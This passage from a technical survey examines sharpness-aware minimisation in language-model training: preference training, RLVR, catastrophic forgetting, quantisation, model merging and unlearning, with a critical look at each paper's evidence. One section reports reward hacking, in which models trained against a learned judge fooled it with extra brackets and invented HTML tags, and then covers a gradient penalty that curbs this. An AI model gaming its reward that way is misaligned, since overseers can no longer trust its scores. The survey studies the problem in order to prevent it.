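| SLiC-HF | 54.7 → 62.2 | 31.4 → 32.8 | 8.9 → 10.6 | 19.1 → 21.1 | 5.05 → 5.22 |
| CPO | 58.2 → 59.9 | 39.4 → 45.4 | 9.0 → 13.3 | 19.2 → 21.4 | 5.22 → 5.49 |

Every score improved with Logits-SAM, and computation was nearly equal, but Logits-SAM received more tuning. Its radius was chosen from three values, while DPO without SAM ran with recommended settings. The choice of radius matters a lot, since at 0.001, ten times the best value, DPO's TL;DR score fell to 29.9, well below its score without SAM. The paper also reports no repeated runs. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.2 points per score, which is more than DPO gained from Logits-SAM on that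 benchmark.

The radii are also surprisingly small for such gains. A perturbation of length $\rho$ in the output matrix moves the logits by at most $\rho\|\phi\|$. Pythia-2.8B's final hidden state has 2,560 normalised entries, so its length is about 50 unless learned scaling changes it. With that length, DPO's radius of 0.0001 moves the logits by at most 0.005. In the three-answer example, that leaves the preferred answer at 0.144, the same as without SAM. Small differences can build up over a run, but this mechanism seems unlikely to produce a four-point gain.

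GPT-5-mini judged the Pythia answers, GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers on the other two benchmarks. All three judges come from OpenAI, and no two scored the same answers, so the results don't show whether the gains depend on the judge.

A safety test on a third model family measured how often Gemma-2B-IT refused harmful requests. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with Logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%. These percentages match a test set of 65 prompts, so the two DPO runs differ by three prompts. Logits-SAM had a larger effect when combined with a filter on the training pairs, raising the refusal rate from 78.5% with the filter alone to 87.7%.

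### Flat-RLVR and the confidence gap

RLVR often raises the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt (Pass@1). But when each model gets hundreds of attempts per problem, the model from before RLVR sometimes solves more. Training seems to concentrate probability on correct answers that were already likely, at the expense of rarer correct ones. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) use SAM to counter this in *Flat-RLVR*. They describe this as the first use of SAM after a language model's pretraining, but Logits-SAM appeared seven months earlier.

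For two correct answers to a prompt, a likely one $o_h$ and an unlikely one $o_l$, they define the confidence gap as

$$D=\log\frac{p(o_h|x)}{p(o_l|x)}.$$

Their one-step lemma expands a SAM update in the radius. Let $s_i=\nabla\log p(o_i|x)$ for each of the $G$ answers in a group, and let $\alpha$ be the learning rate. Then

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha\left(g-\rho\frac{Mg}{\|g\|}\right)+R,\qquad g=\frac1G\sum_i A_is_i,\quad M=\frac1G\sum_i A_is_is_i^\top,$$

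with the remaining terms in $R$. Compared with plain GRPO, the gap changes by a further $-\alpha\rho C$ plus a remainder, where $C=(s_h-s_l)^\top Mg/\|g\|$. If $C$ is positive and the remainder is small, SAM slows the growth of the gap.

The lemma doesn't show that $C$ is positive. The proposition built on it assumes that the $\alpha\rho C$ terms sum to at least the total remainder, but this restates the conclusion. In a small example with the opposite sign, a model chooses among four answers and has one weight for each logit. Two answers are correct, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, two are wrong, with 0.2 each, and the group contains each answer once. A GRPO step raises both correct logits equally, so the gap between them stays the same. With a SAM perturbation of length 0.5, the gradient is 0.301 for the likelier correct answer and 0.219 for the other, so SAM widens the gap.

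The measurements support the claim better than the theory does. On a fixed set of answers, the gap grew less with SAM than with GRPO, and rare correct answers kept more of their probability.

### What the full method does

Plain SAM lowered single-attempt accuracy, so Kim, Lee and Yoon applied SAM only at every tenth step, reduced the radius from 0.01 to 0.002 over the run, and multiplied it by the share of correct answers in the batch. They also subtracted the mean from each row of the gradient. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO scored 15.2% with one attempt and 63.1% with 256 attempts. Applying SAM every tenth step without the other changes gave 9.8% and 64.6%, and the full method gave 15.0% and 67.5%. Scaling the radius by the success rate alone restored single-attempt accuracy. The ablation doesn't include the gradient change without SAM, so some of the gain could come from the gradient change.

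Another departure from SAM is easy to miss. To save memory, the code keeps only the length of the first gradient, and then restores the weights by subtracting a perturbation calculated from the second gradient. This leaves an error of about

$$-\frac{\rho^2}{\|g\|}\nabla\|g\|,$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the loss. The error is small, but it stays in the weights, and the learning rate, here one millionth, does not scale it down. It happens to point towards smaller gradients, so it acts as an extra flatness penalty. Flat-RLVR's results may therefore not carry over to code that restores the weights exactly.

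These are averages over three seeds. The first seven rows cover five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO. The last column is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

| Model | Training method | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 15.6 → 15.2 | 64.8 → 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 16.3 → 16.3 | 65.2 → 68.6 |
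| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | CISPO | 15.7 → 15.6 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 6.5 → 6.5 | 48.4 → 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | DAPO | 6.7 → 6.4 | 47.9 → 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | CISPO | 6.7 → 6.6 | 47.4 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO | 18.5 → 18.2 | 59.4 → 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct (code) | GRPO | 56.7 → 54.5 | 85.6 → 89.6 |

Both model families improve, though Llama improves less. The gains come almost entirely from very small benchmarks. In the first row, most of the 2.5-point gain comes from three competition sets of 30 problems each and amounts to about four more solved problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the score with 256 attempts changed by between −1.5 and +0.3 points.

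SAM added almost no computation time, because most of the time goes into generating answers. On the 3B model, a SAM step took 90.56 seconds and an ordinary step took 90.17. The experiments lack a baseline of GRPO with less training. On the coding task, the model before RLVR scored 42.3% with one attempt and 91.5% with 256, so Flat-RLVR falls between that model and GRPO on both measures. Stopping GRPO early could have a similar effect. This is less likely to explain the mathematics results, because Flat-RLVR also solved problems that the starting model could not.

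### Flat rewards and imperfect judges

Flatness might also help when the reward is unreliable. A model can learn to exploit the faults of a learned reward or a judge, which is called reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that such faults often appear as sharp peaks in the reward. They penalise the squared length of the gradient, using a second gradient computed a short step uphill on the loss. At one setting of the penalty, the update is SAM without the division by $\|g\|$.

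They trained Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with either a rule or a 1.5-billion-weight model deciding which answers were right. These are the true accuracies on test problems:

| Reward in training | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
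| Model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gains with the judge are far larger than the variation between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3.8 points on the 0.5B model. These gains are the clearest benefit of a flatness method in this area, though all the models belong to one family. In a separate instruction-following test, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 6.4 points at three model sizes. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final results in that test, so the result may not hold for other judges.

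According to the theory, if the reward is flat in weight space, the policy is robust to small changes in its actions, and the reward is then more accurate. The theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, and a true reward that changes little between similar actions. Text fits these assumptions poorly, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A reward can also be flat and wrong over a wide region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could then encourage reward hacking.

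Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, define robustness by the model's outputs instead. They maximise the lowest average reward among all policies within a given KL divergence of the current one. This gives the objective $-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-R/\lambda}]$, where $R$ is an answer's reward. When $\lambda$ is large, the objective is approximately the average reward minus the variance of the reward divided by $2\lambda$. It gives extra weight to low-reward answers and needs no second gradient.

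Flatness arguments can also support conflicting methods. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, start from nearly the same generalisation bound as SAM and reduce the gradient by giving less weight to unlikely tokens. Their method raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on logic puzzles from 0.42 to 0.63. But this weighting could make the model lose more of the rare answers that Flat-RLVR is designed to preserve.

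### Choices specific to these settings

The ascent gradient should be computed on complete comparisons. In DPO, this means that both answers in a pair contribute to the same perturbation. In GRPO, all the answers to a prompt should contribute, since the advantages compare them with each other. Taking the ascent step on a quarter of the batch is riskier than in supervised training. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 74% of its groups of six contain no correct answer and give no gradient. With four such prompts, there is a 29% chance that none gives a gradient, and SAM would then scale whatever noise remained to the full radius. The full batch is a better default because the second gradient adds so little computation here.

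Strictly, the second gradient in reinforcement learning requires new answers from the perturbed model, but Ackermann and colleagues reused the original ones and found this sufficient. In their runs, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.06 seconds without the penalty and 0.15 with it, so sampling again would nearly double the training time. GRPO can correct part of the mismatch between the old answers and the perturbed model, because it weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. This works only if the code keeps the sampling probabilities from before the perturbation. If it recalculates them afterwards, every ratio becomes 1 and the correction disappears. If many ratios are far from 1, the perturbation radius is too large for the old answers.

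Which layers to perturb is another open choice. Logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer, while Ackermann and colleagues leave the output and embedding layers unperturbed for stability. Logits-SAM's perturbation is so small that 16-bit rounding can erase it, so its second set of logits should be computed in 32 bits.

Training with a KL penalty requires deciding whether to include the penalty's gradient in the ascent step as well as the descent step. Once the model has moved away from its reference, this gradient can dominate the ascent step on a batch with few informative groups. The step then moves the model further from the reference instead of towards lower reward. Adding the penalty only in the descent step would avoid this. The main experiments provide little evidence on this choice, since Flat-RLVR sets the penalty to zero and Ackermann and colleagues replace it. In DPO, the reference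 is part of the loss, so the reward and penalty can't be separated this way. The reference probabilities must still come from unperturbed weights, which is easy to get wrong when an adapter-trained model and its reference share an output layer.

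## Keeping pretrained abilities through later changes to the weights

A fine-tuned model can score well on its new task and still have lost much of what it could do before. The case for flatness is more direct for keeping those earlier abilities than for accuracy on new data, because fine-tuning moves the weights away from a point where the pretraining loss is low. The harm depends on how steeply that loss rises along the way.

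### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write this argument as a formula. Let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the pretrained weights $w_0$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the pretraining loss $L_{\text{pre}}$ at $w_0$. After long pretraining the gradient is small, so the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion dominates:

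$$L_{\text{pre}}(w_0+\Delta)-L_{\text{pre}}(w_0)\approx\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Forgetting is therefore about half the squared distance times that curvature.

Suppose the pretraining loss near its minimum is $5a^2+b^2$, which has curvature 10 along $a$ and 2 along $b$. Moving 0.2 from the minimum along $a$ raises the loss by 0.2, while the same move along $b$ raises it by 0.04. A shorter move also reduces the rise. Halving the move along $a$ cuts it to 0.05, nearly as low as for the full move along $b$.

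The Hessian of a base model's loss can have a low largest eigenvalue or a low trace while the loss is still steep in the direction that a particular fine-tuning run takes. Whoever pretrains the model usually doesn't know that direction, so they can only lower curvature in general and hope that this lowers it there too.

### SAM during fine-tuning

Most people can only apply SAM during fine-tuning. It then flattens the new task's loss, whereas forgetting depends on the pretraining loss. Suppose the new task in the example above has two equally good solutions. Its loss has curvature 1 in every direction at $(0.2,\,0)$ and curvature 5 at $(0,\,0.2)$. SAM favours the first solution, where the pretraining loss has risen five times as much as at the second. The two losses may well have similar shapes in a real language model, since the same layers process both kinds of text, but only experiments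 can show whether they do.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, ran such an experiment. (They are not the Li, Zhang and He who proposed BAR.) They first tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions. They then continued on a second dataset with either two passes of AdamW or one pass of SAM, which take about the same computation. These scores are averages over general benchmarks of knowledge, understanding, reasoning and school exams:

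| Model | Second dataset | Before | After AdamW | After SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | ShareGPT (conversations) | 51.9 | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama2-7B | Open-Platypus (reasoning) | 51.9 | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama2-7B | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 51.9 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama2-13B | Open-Platypus (reasoning) | 61.5 | 52.2 | 62.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Open-Platypus (reasoning) | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

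SAM prevented about half of the damage from MetaMathQA and nearly all of the damage in the other Llama2 runs. TinyLlama's knowledge score could not fall much, since at 23% it was already no better than guessing. The shorter SAM run doesn't explain the difference, because Llama2-7B scored 45.1 to 45.7 after a single pass of AdamW.

The study doesn't show that SAM learned as much from the second dataset as AdamW did. Li and colleagues checked this only on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TruthfulQA, where SAM and AdamW scored within 0.4 points of each other. But HellaSwag scores rose from 65 to about 72–74 regardless of the training dataset, so they are weak evidence of what the model learned from Open-Platypus. The study reports neither the fine-tuning loss nor how far the weights moved. It also used a radius of 2, 13 times the largest radius Bahri and colleagues chose for T5. If such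 a large perturbation weakened learning, it would also reduce forgetting.

All six AdamW runs with Llama2-7B scored exactly 50.00% on a pronoun test with two possible answers. A model that always gives the same answer would get that score on a balanced test, so part of the damage may be a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of knowledge.

Remedies that take less compute also did quite well in the same study. Fine-tuning on Open-Platypus with AdamW gave an average score of 45.2. Mixing old data into the training raised this to 48.1, and averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning raised it to 51.0. SAM alone scored 52.2, and adding either remedy to SAM lowered its score slightly.

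Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness, based on three models tuned on different data. Across these models, the knowledge score fell from 40.5 to 33.5 to 23.3, while an average of three sharpness measures rose from 74.6 to 76.1 to 78.5. Three models in the expected order are weak evidence of causation, particularly when their sharpness values differ by only about 5%.

*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports smaller effects in a later, better-controlled test that compares forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. Its experiments build on Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises each matrix's momentum before applying it. On a small GPT-2 model, four ways of adding a loss-based perturbation to Muon reduced forgetting by 4% to 16%, while a random perturbation increased it slightly, so the perturbation's direction seems to matter. The choice of base optimiser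 mattered more, since Muon caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW. However, the model was pretrained with AdamW, and changing optimisers for fine-tuning may itself be harmful.

Researchers also use SAM to preserve old abilities in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. *C-Flat++* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAM's measure of sharpness can favour sharper minima in some settings, and proposes a different flatness objective. TRAM may also help preserve pretrained abilities, since some of its variants kept representations closer to the pretrained ones.

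### SAM before fine-tuning

Applying SAM during pretraining fits the curvature argument much better, because it flattens the pretraining loss, which has to stay low when the weights later change. Watts and colleagues tested this with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained language models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW or SAM with a radius of 0.05. They then fine-tuned all the models with ordinary AdamW on five datasets covering code, two kinds of mathematics, instructions and music.

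Watts and colleagues fine-tuned every base model at dozens of learning rates, because a run that learns less also tends to forget less, and comparing a single run per model would therefore have been unfair. For each run they recorded the loss on the new data and on pretraining data, then compared the best combinations of the two losses that each base model could reach.

The models pretrained with SAM had a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and pretraining loss on all five datasets, although their pretraining loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly worse. The largest reported gain was for the model with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it to the same loss on code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.1 when it had been pretrained with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. The gain was smallest on the instruction data, probably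 because that text is closest to the pretraining text.

SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. This fits a pattern known as catastrophic overtraining, in which a model pretrained for longer is better before fine-tuning but forgets more during it. The 192-billion-token run used 3,200 tokens per weight, about 160 times the ratio usually considered optimal for training compute. Small models for practical use often have similar ratios.

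Watts and colleagues found that models pretrained with SAM forgot less than other base models with equal pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM's advantage doesn't come only from learning more slowly and so stopping short of the fragile stage. The advantage also remained when fine-tuning included elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the old data.

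Watts and colleagues then checked the curvature formula on the 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. The quadratic estimate was usually higher than the actual loss, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. It also became less accurate with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, SAM's models had lower curvature along the direction in which they moved. Watts and colleagues conclude that this lower curvature, rather than a shorter move, explains the gain. But they plot only the curvature, not the distance, so a shorter move could still explain part of the gain.

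### A short SAM phase on an existing model

SAM doubles the computation, which rules it out for most large pretraining runs. Much of the benefit remains if SAM runs only at the end of training, while the learning rate decays. In the small models, the decay took up the last 10% of training, so SAM added about 10% to the total computation.

Watts and colleagues tried the same idea on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more tokens with either AdamW or SAM during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Using SAM only in this phase added about 1% to the model's total training computation. The SAM phase would take about 17 days on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, so a well-equipped user could repeat it.

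Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly weaker, with an average of 42.9 on ten benchmarks against 43.2. After fine-tuning to equal loss, it had lost less of its benchmark performance on three of the four datasets:

| Fine-tuning dataset | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | No improvement |

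The paper is inconsistent about music. The results section describes the model trained with SAM as more robust on all four datasets but gives no figure for MusicPile, and the conclusion says that SAM did not help there. Music was one of the areas where SAM had helped the small models most, so the gains may depend on the data in ways that nobody yet understands.

Watts and colleagues measured how far both models' scores fell from the stronger model's 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW. However, they list only one random seed for mid-training, and each percentage depends on the fine-tuning loss at which they compared the models. The experiments also cover only full supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to adapters, preference training or reinforcement learning.

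### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen, to save memory. The rounding changes nearly every weight a little, so the curvature argument applies here too. If the permitted values are a distance $s$ apart, rounding errors behave roughly like independent noise with variance $s^2/12$. As with Gaussian noise, the expected rise in loss is half the variance times the trace:

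$$\frac{s^2}{24}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Wen and colleagues found that SAM with very small batches lowers the trace, so it should make a model more robust to rounding.

Results from the small models support this. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss of the 60-million-weight model by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. After far more tokens, quantisation raised the loss two to three times as much with AdamW as with SAM. SAM's models also degraded less when Watts and colleagues added random noise to the weights.

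For OLMo-2-1B the headline result is a 40% smaller loss from 4-bit quantisation, but most of that comes from one benchmark:

| | AdamW, before → after | SAM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 43.2 → 38.9 | 42.9 → 40.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 44.0 → 21.6 | 42.5 → 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 → 40.8 | 43.0 → 41.2 |

Without GSM8K, the reduction is about 17% instead of 40%. GSM8K problems need several correct steps in a row, so small errors may build up more than in multiple-choice tests. The large gain on GSM8K may well be real, but it makes the 40% figure less representative of quantisation in general.

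### Learning rates can flatten the loss too

Watts and colleagues also found that raising the peak learning rate in pretraining reduced forgetting, as did shortening the final period in which the learning rate decays. Neither change needs a second gradient, so both take less compute than sharpness-aware minimisation.

The usual explanation is the edge of stability. On the loss $\tfrac12cx^2$, one gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

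$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta c)\,x_t .$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $c$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. With a curvature of 10, a learning rate of 0.19 multiplies the offset $x$ from the minimum by −0.9 at each step and training converges, while 0.21 multiplies it by −1.1 and training diverges. Gradient descent therefore can't settle where the curvature is above $2/\eta$. In neural networks, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about this value, and then stays near it. A higher learning rate lowers this limit and decaying the learning rate raises it, so the weights can move into sharper regions near the end of training.

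This account comes from gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas language models are trained with small batches and AdamW. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, acknowledge that no one has proved that the same dynamics hold in that setting, but their measurements fit the account. They estimated sharpness from how much random noise in the weights changed a model's predictions. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose quickly when the rate began to decay. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is a correlation.

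The pretraining settings that reduced forgetting differed from those that gave the best base model. For the 60-million-weight model, Watts and colleagues got the lowest pretraining loss when the learning rate decayed over the last 20% of training, but the least forgetting when it decayed over the last 5%. Robustness to quantisation kept improving up to the highest peak learning rate they tried, which was ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. They ran these sweeps only at this model size.

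Larger experiments suggest the same. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each. Without decay, the 8-billion-weight model had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points above the best model pretrained with decay. The smaller model gained 0.3 points without decay, and decay made its Hessian's trace two to three times as large. The scores measure overall performance after fine-tuning, however, and don't isolate forgetting.

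*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) also reports lower quantisation error with larger learning rates when the rest of the training recipe is fixed. Averaging checkpoints gave a worse full-precision model than decaying the learning rate, but a better model after rounding to 3 bits.

It is therefore unclear whether SAM is worth the extra compute in pretraining. Watts and colleagues gave SAM the learning rate that minimised AdamW's pretraining loss and did not compare it directly with AdamW at a higher rate. A fair test would tune the learning rate, the decay period and the radius together, and plot base quality against forgetting for both methods.

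### Use a low learning rate in fine-tuning

The advice reverses for fine-tuning, where a lower learning rate usually protects pretrained abilities. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each. When two runs reached the same training loss, the one with the higher learning rate had lost more general ability, and its internal representations had moved further from the pretrained ones. They argue that the change in representations grows in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. This explanation can't be complete, because with a single weight and no overshooting, runs that reach the same loss have moved the weight equally far, whatever the step size. Overshooting in steep directions probably contributes.

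That would also explain why a sharper base model behaved as though it were fine-tuned with a higher learning rate. In the equation above, the curvature and the learning rate appear only as a product, so doubling either one has the same effect.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning runs with similar gains on the new task differed greatly in how well they preserved pretrained abilities, and that low learning rates caused little forgetting. Choosing checkpoints by both gain and retention made ordinary fine-tuning highly competitive with SDFT, a method that aims to avoid forgetting.

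Anyone who wants to use SAM against forgetting should therefore try several lower learning rates with the base optimiser first. SAM justifies computing a second gradient at each step only if, at the same new-task score, it preserves more of the pretrained abilities than the best of those runs. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate for SAM and AdamW, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

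### Merging fine-tuned models

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one model by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. Let $\tau_t=w_t-w_0$ be the change that fine-tuning on task $t$ made to the pretrained weights. The merged model has weights

$$w_{\text{merged}}=w_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t ,$$

where the $\alpha_t$ are chosen coefficients. Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, look at this from the side of one task's model. Merging moves its weights by

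$$(\alpha_t-1)\,\tau_t+\sum_{s\ne t}\alpha_s\tau_s .$$

If the loss on task $t$ is flat around $w_t$, this move should do little harm. Here it makes sense to use SAM during fine-tuning, since the new task's own loss must stay low after the move. The other tasks' changes aren't known during fine-tuning, so Lee and colleagues use ASAM's perturbation as a stand-in for them.

Two sizes of CLIP were fine-tuned on eight image datasets, and the resulting models were merged in three ways. Task arithmetic searches for good coefficients, and TIES also drops the less important weight changes. The last column shows the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate models' accuracy.

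| Model | Merging method | Accuracy, ordinary → ASAM | Relative to separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Plain average | 65.7 → 66.8 | 72.9 → 73.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | Task arithmetic | 68.2 → 69.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | TIES | 74.6 → 75.5 | 82.3 → 82.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain average | 71.6 → 71.8 | 77.4 → 77.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Task arithmetic | 73.4 → 76.8 | 79.3 → 82.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | TIES | 77.9 → 80.1 | 84.0 → 86.2 |

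ASAM helped in all six cases. The values in the last column also rose each time, so the gain doesn't come only from better separate models. But most of the gains are about a point or less, and ASAM used twice the computation for the same number of steps.

The theory fits plain averaging poorly. With eight tasks, each $\alpha_t$ is one eighth, so averaging keeps only one eighth of a model's own change and adds the same share of the others' changes. Losing seven eighths of its own change moves the model a long way back towards the pretrained weights, whereas the theory concerns small random perturbations. This may be why ASAM gained only 0.3 points with plain averaging on the larger model.

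Fine-tuning methods designed for merging can make a bigger difference than ASAM. One of them trains a linear approximation of the model around its pretrained weights, and adding it to ASAM raised the accuracy of task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 from 69.5% to 79.4%. For merging, ASAM is better used with such methods than instead of them.

### Making unlearning last

Sometimes the aim is to remove an ability and keep it from coming back. Unlearning trains a model to remove the influence of chosen data, such as private or copyrighted text, while keeping its other abilities. The removal is often shallow, so a little further training on a few of the removed examples can restore what the model lost.

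Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat that further training as a perturbation of the weights. They minimise

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(w+\epsilon)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(w),$$

where the first loss is low when the chosen information is gone and the second is low when other abilities remain. The ascent step moves the weights towards recovering the information, and the descent step then removes it from there as well. Only the first loss gets a perturbation.

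On two unlearning benchmarks, SAM and other smoothing methods, such as weight averaging, made unlearning more resistant to further training. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) connects SAM with resistance to relearning and applies the idea to removing false descriptions from models that process images. In both cases SAM protects against weight changes within a chosen radius, but continued training can move the weights far beyond it.

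## Checking whether flatness explains a gain

A fair trial shows whether SAM improves a fine-tuned model, but not whether a flatter minimum caused the improvement. Someone who only wants a better score on one task can ignore the cause. Knowing it matters for predicting where else SAM will help and for deciding whether to try a method designed to find even flatter minima.

Measuring the sharpness of the finished models is a useful first check, but if the SAM model is both flatter and better, the perturbation could have caused each effect separately. It is more informative to flatten models in some other way and see whether they also improve, or to find cases where the flatter model doesn't perform better on test data. In the TRAM experiments, for example, SAM's models were sharper than Adam's on unseen languages but still more accurate. The curvature of the pretraining loss does, however,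 directly affect how much a model forgets during fine-tuning.

### Sharpness and test error across trained models

Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness in several large pools of models. They checked whether sharpness rose and fell with test error, or whether the flattest models all generalised well even if some sharp ones did too.

Their main measure was worst-case sharpness with the change to each weight scaled to the weight's size, as in ASAM, which deals with the rescaling objection. They computed it on groups of 256 training examples. They summarised each pool of models with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower one. If flat minima generalise better, $\tau$ should be well above zero.

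| Pool | What varied between models | Link between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, augmentation and others | No useful link on ImageNet, negative on three shifted test sets |
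| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | $\tau$ at most 0.04 |
| 200 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixup | $\tau$ of 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | No strong positive link, and $\tau$ of −0.68 in one version |

Test errors in the first pool ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation to explain. Neither pattern appeared in that pool or any other.

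The CLIP result may have little to do with flatness. Higher learning rates tend to give flatter models, but they also move CLIP further from its pretrained features, which work well on unusual images. The learning rate could therefore cause both the flatness and the poor results on shifted data. Training settings also mattered for the residual networks, where sharpness tracked test error closely among models with the same augmentation and mixup settings but not across the whole pool. A correlation across models trained with different recipes, positive or negative, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of flattening.

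The BERT pool avoids this problem because its models differ only in their seed. They all scored about the same on ordinary test examples, so there was little variation to predict, but their error on one set of deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness didn't predict this error either. With 50 models, $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.1, so this comparison could have missed a weak link, but not a strong one.

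Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a simple model to show why no single sharpness measure can work everywhere. The model multiplies pairs of weights to get coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, and predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. With suitable scaling, average sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. For the coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, average sharpness is 1 and 2, while worst-case sharpness is 1 and 0.5. Average sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if they all do. Nobody knows in advance which case a real language task resembles.

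Sharpness also depends on the function being learned. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* found that, in small classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes can make the minimum sharper even when the model classifies new points perfectly.

These studies say more about sharpness as a predictor than about SAM, whose radius varied only in the CIFAR-10 pools.

### Layer-wise and Rényi sharpness

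One reply is that sharpness measured over the whole network hides what happens in single layers. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, mixing each one's weights with those of the original CLIP in varying proportions. Such mixing often gives better results on unusual images than either model alone. The paper tested the mixed models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

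Sharpness of the whole network again failed to predict accuracy, and flatter models did worse. Sharpness in individual layers was more informative. When mixing failed, at least one layer had sharpness near zero. When it succeeded, such a layer appeared at the mixture with the highest accuracy, and accuracy declined after that point. Randomly setting half the weights in the affected layers to zero prevented the collapse in two failing models.

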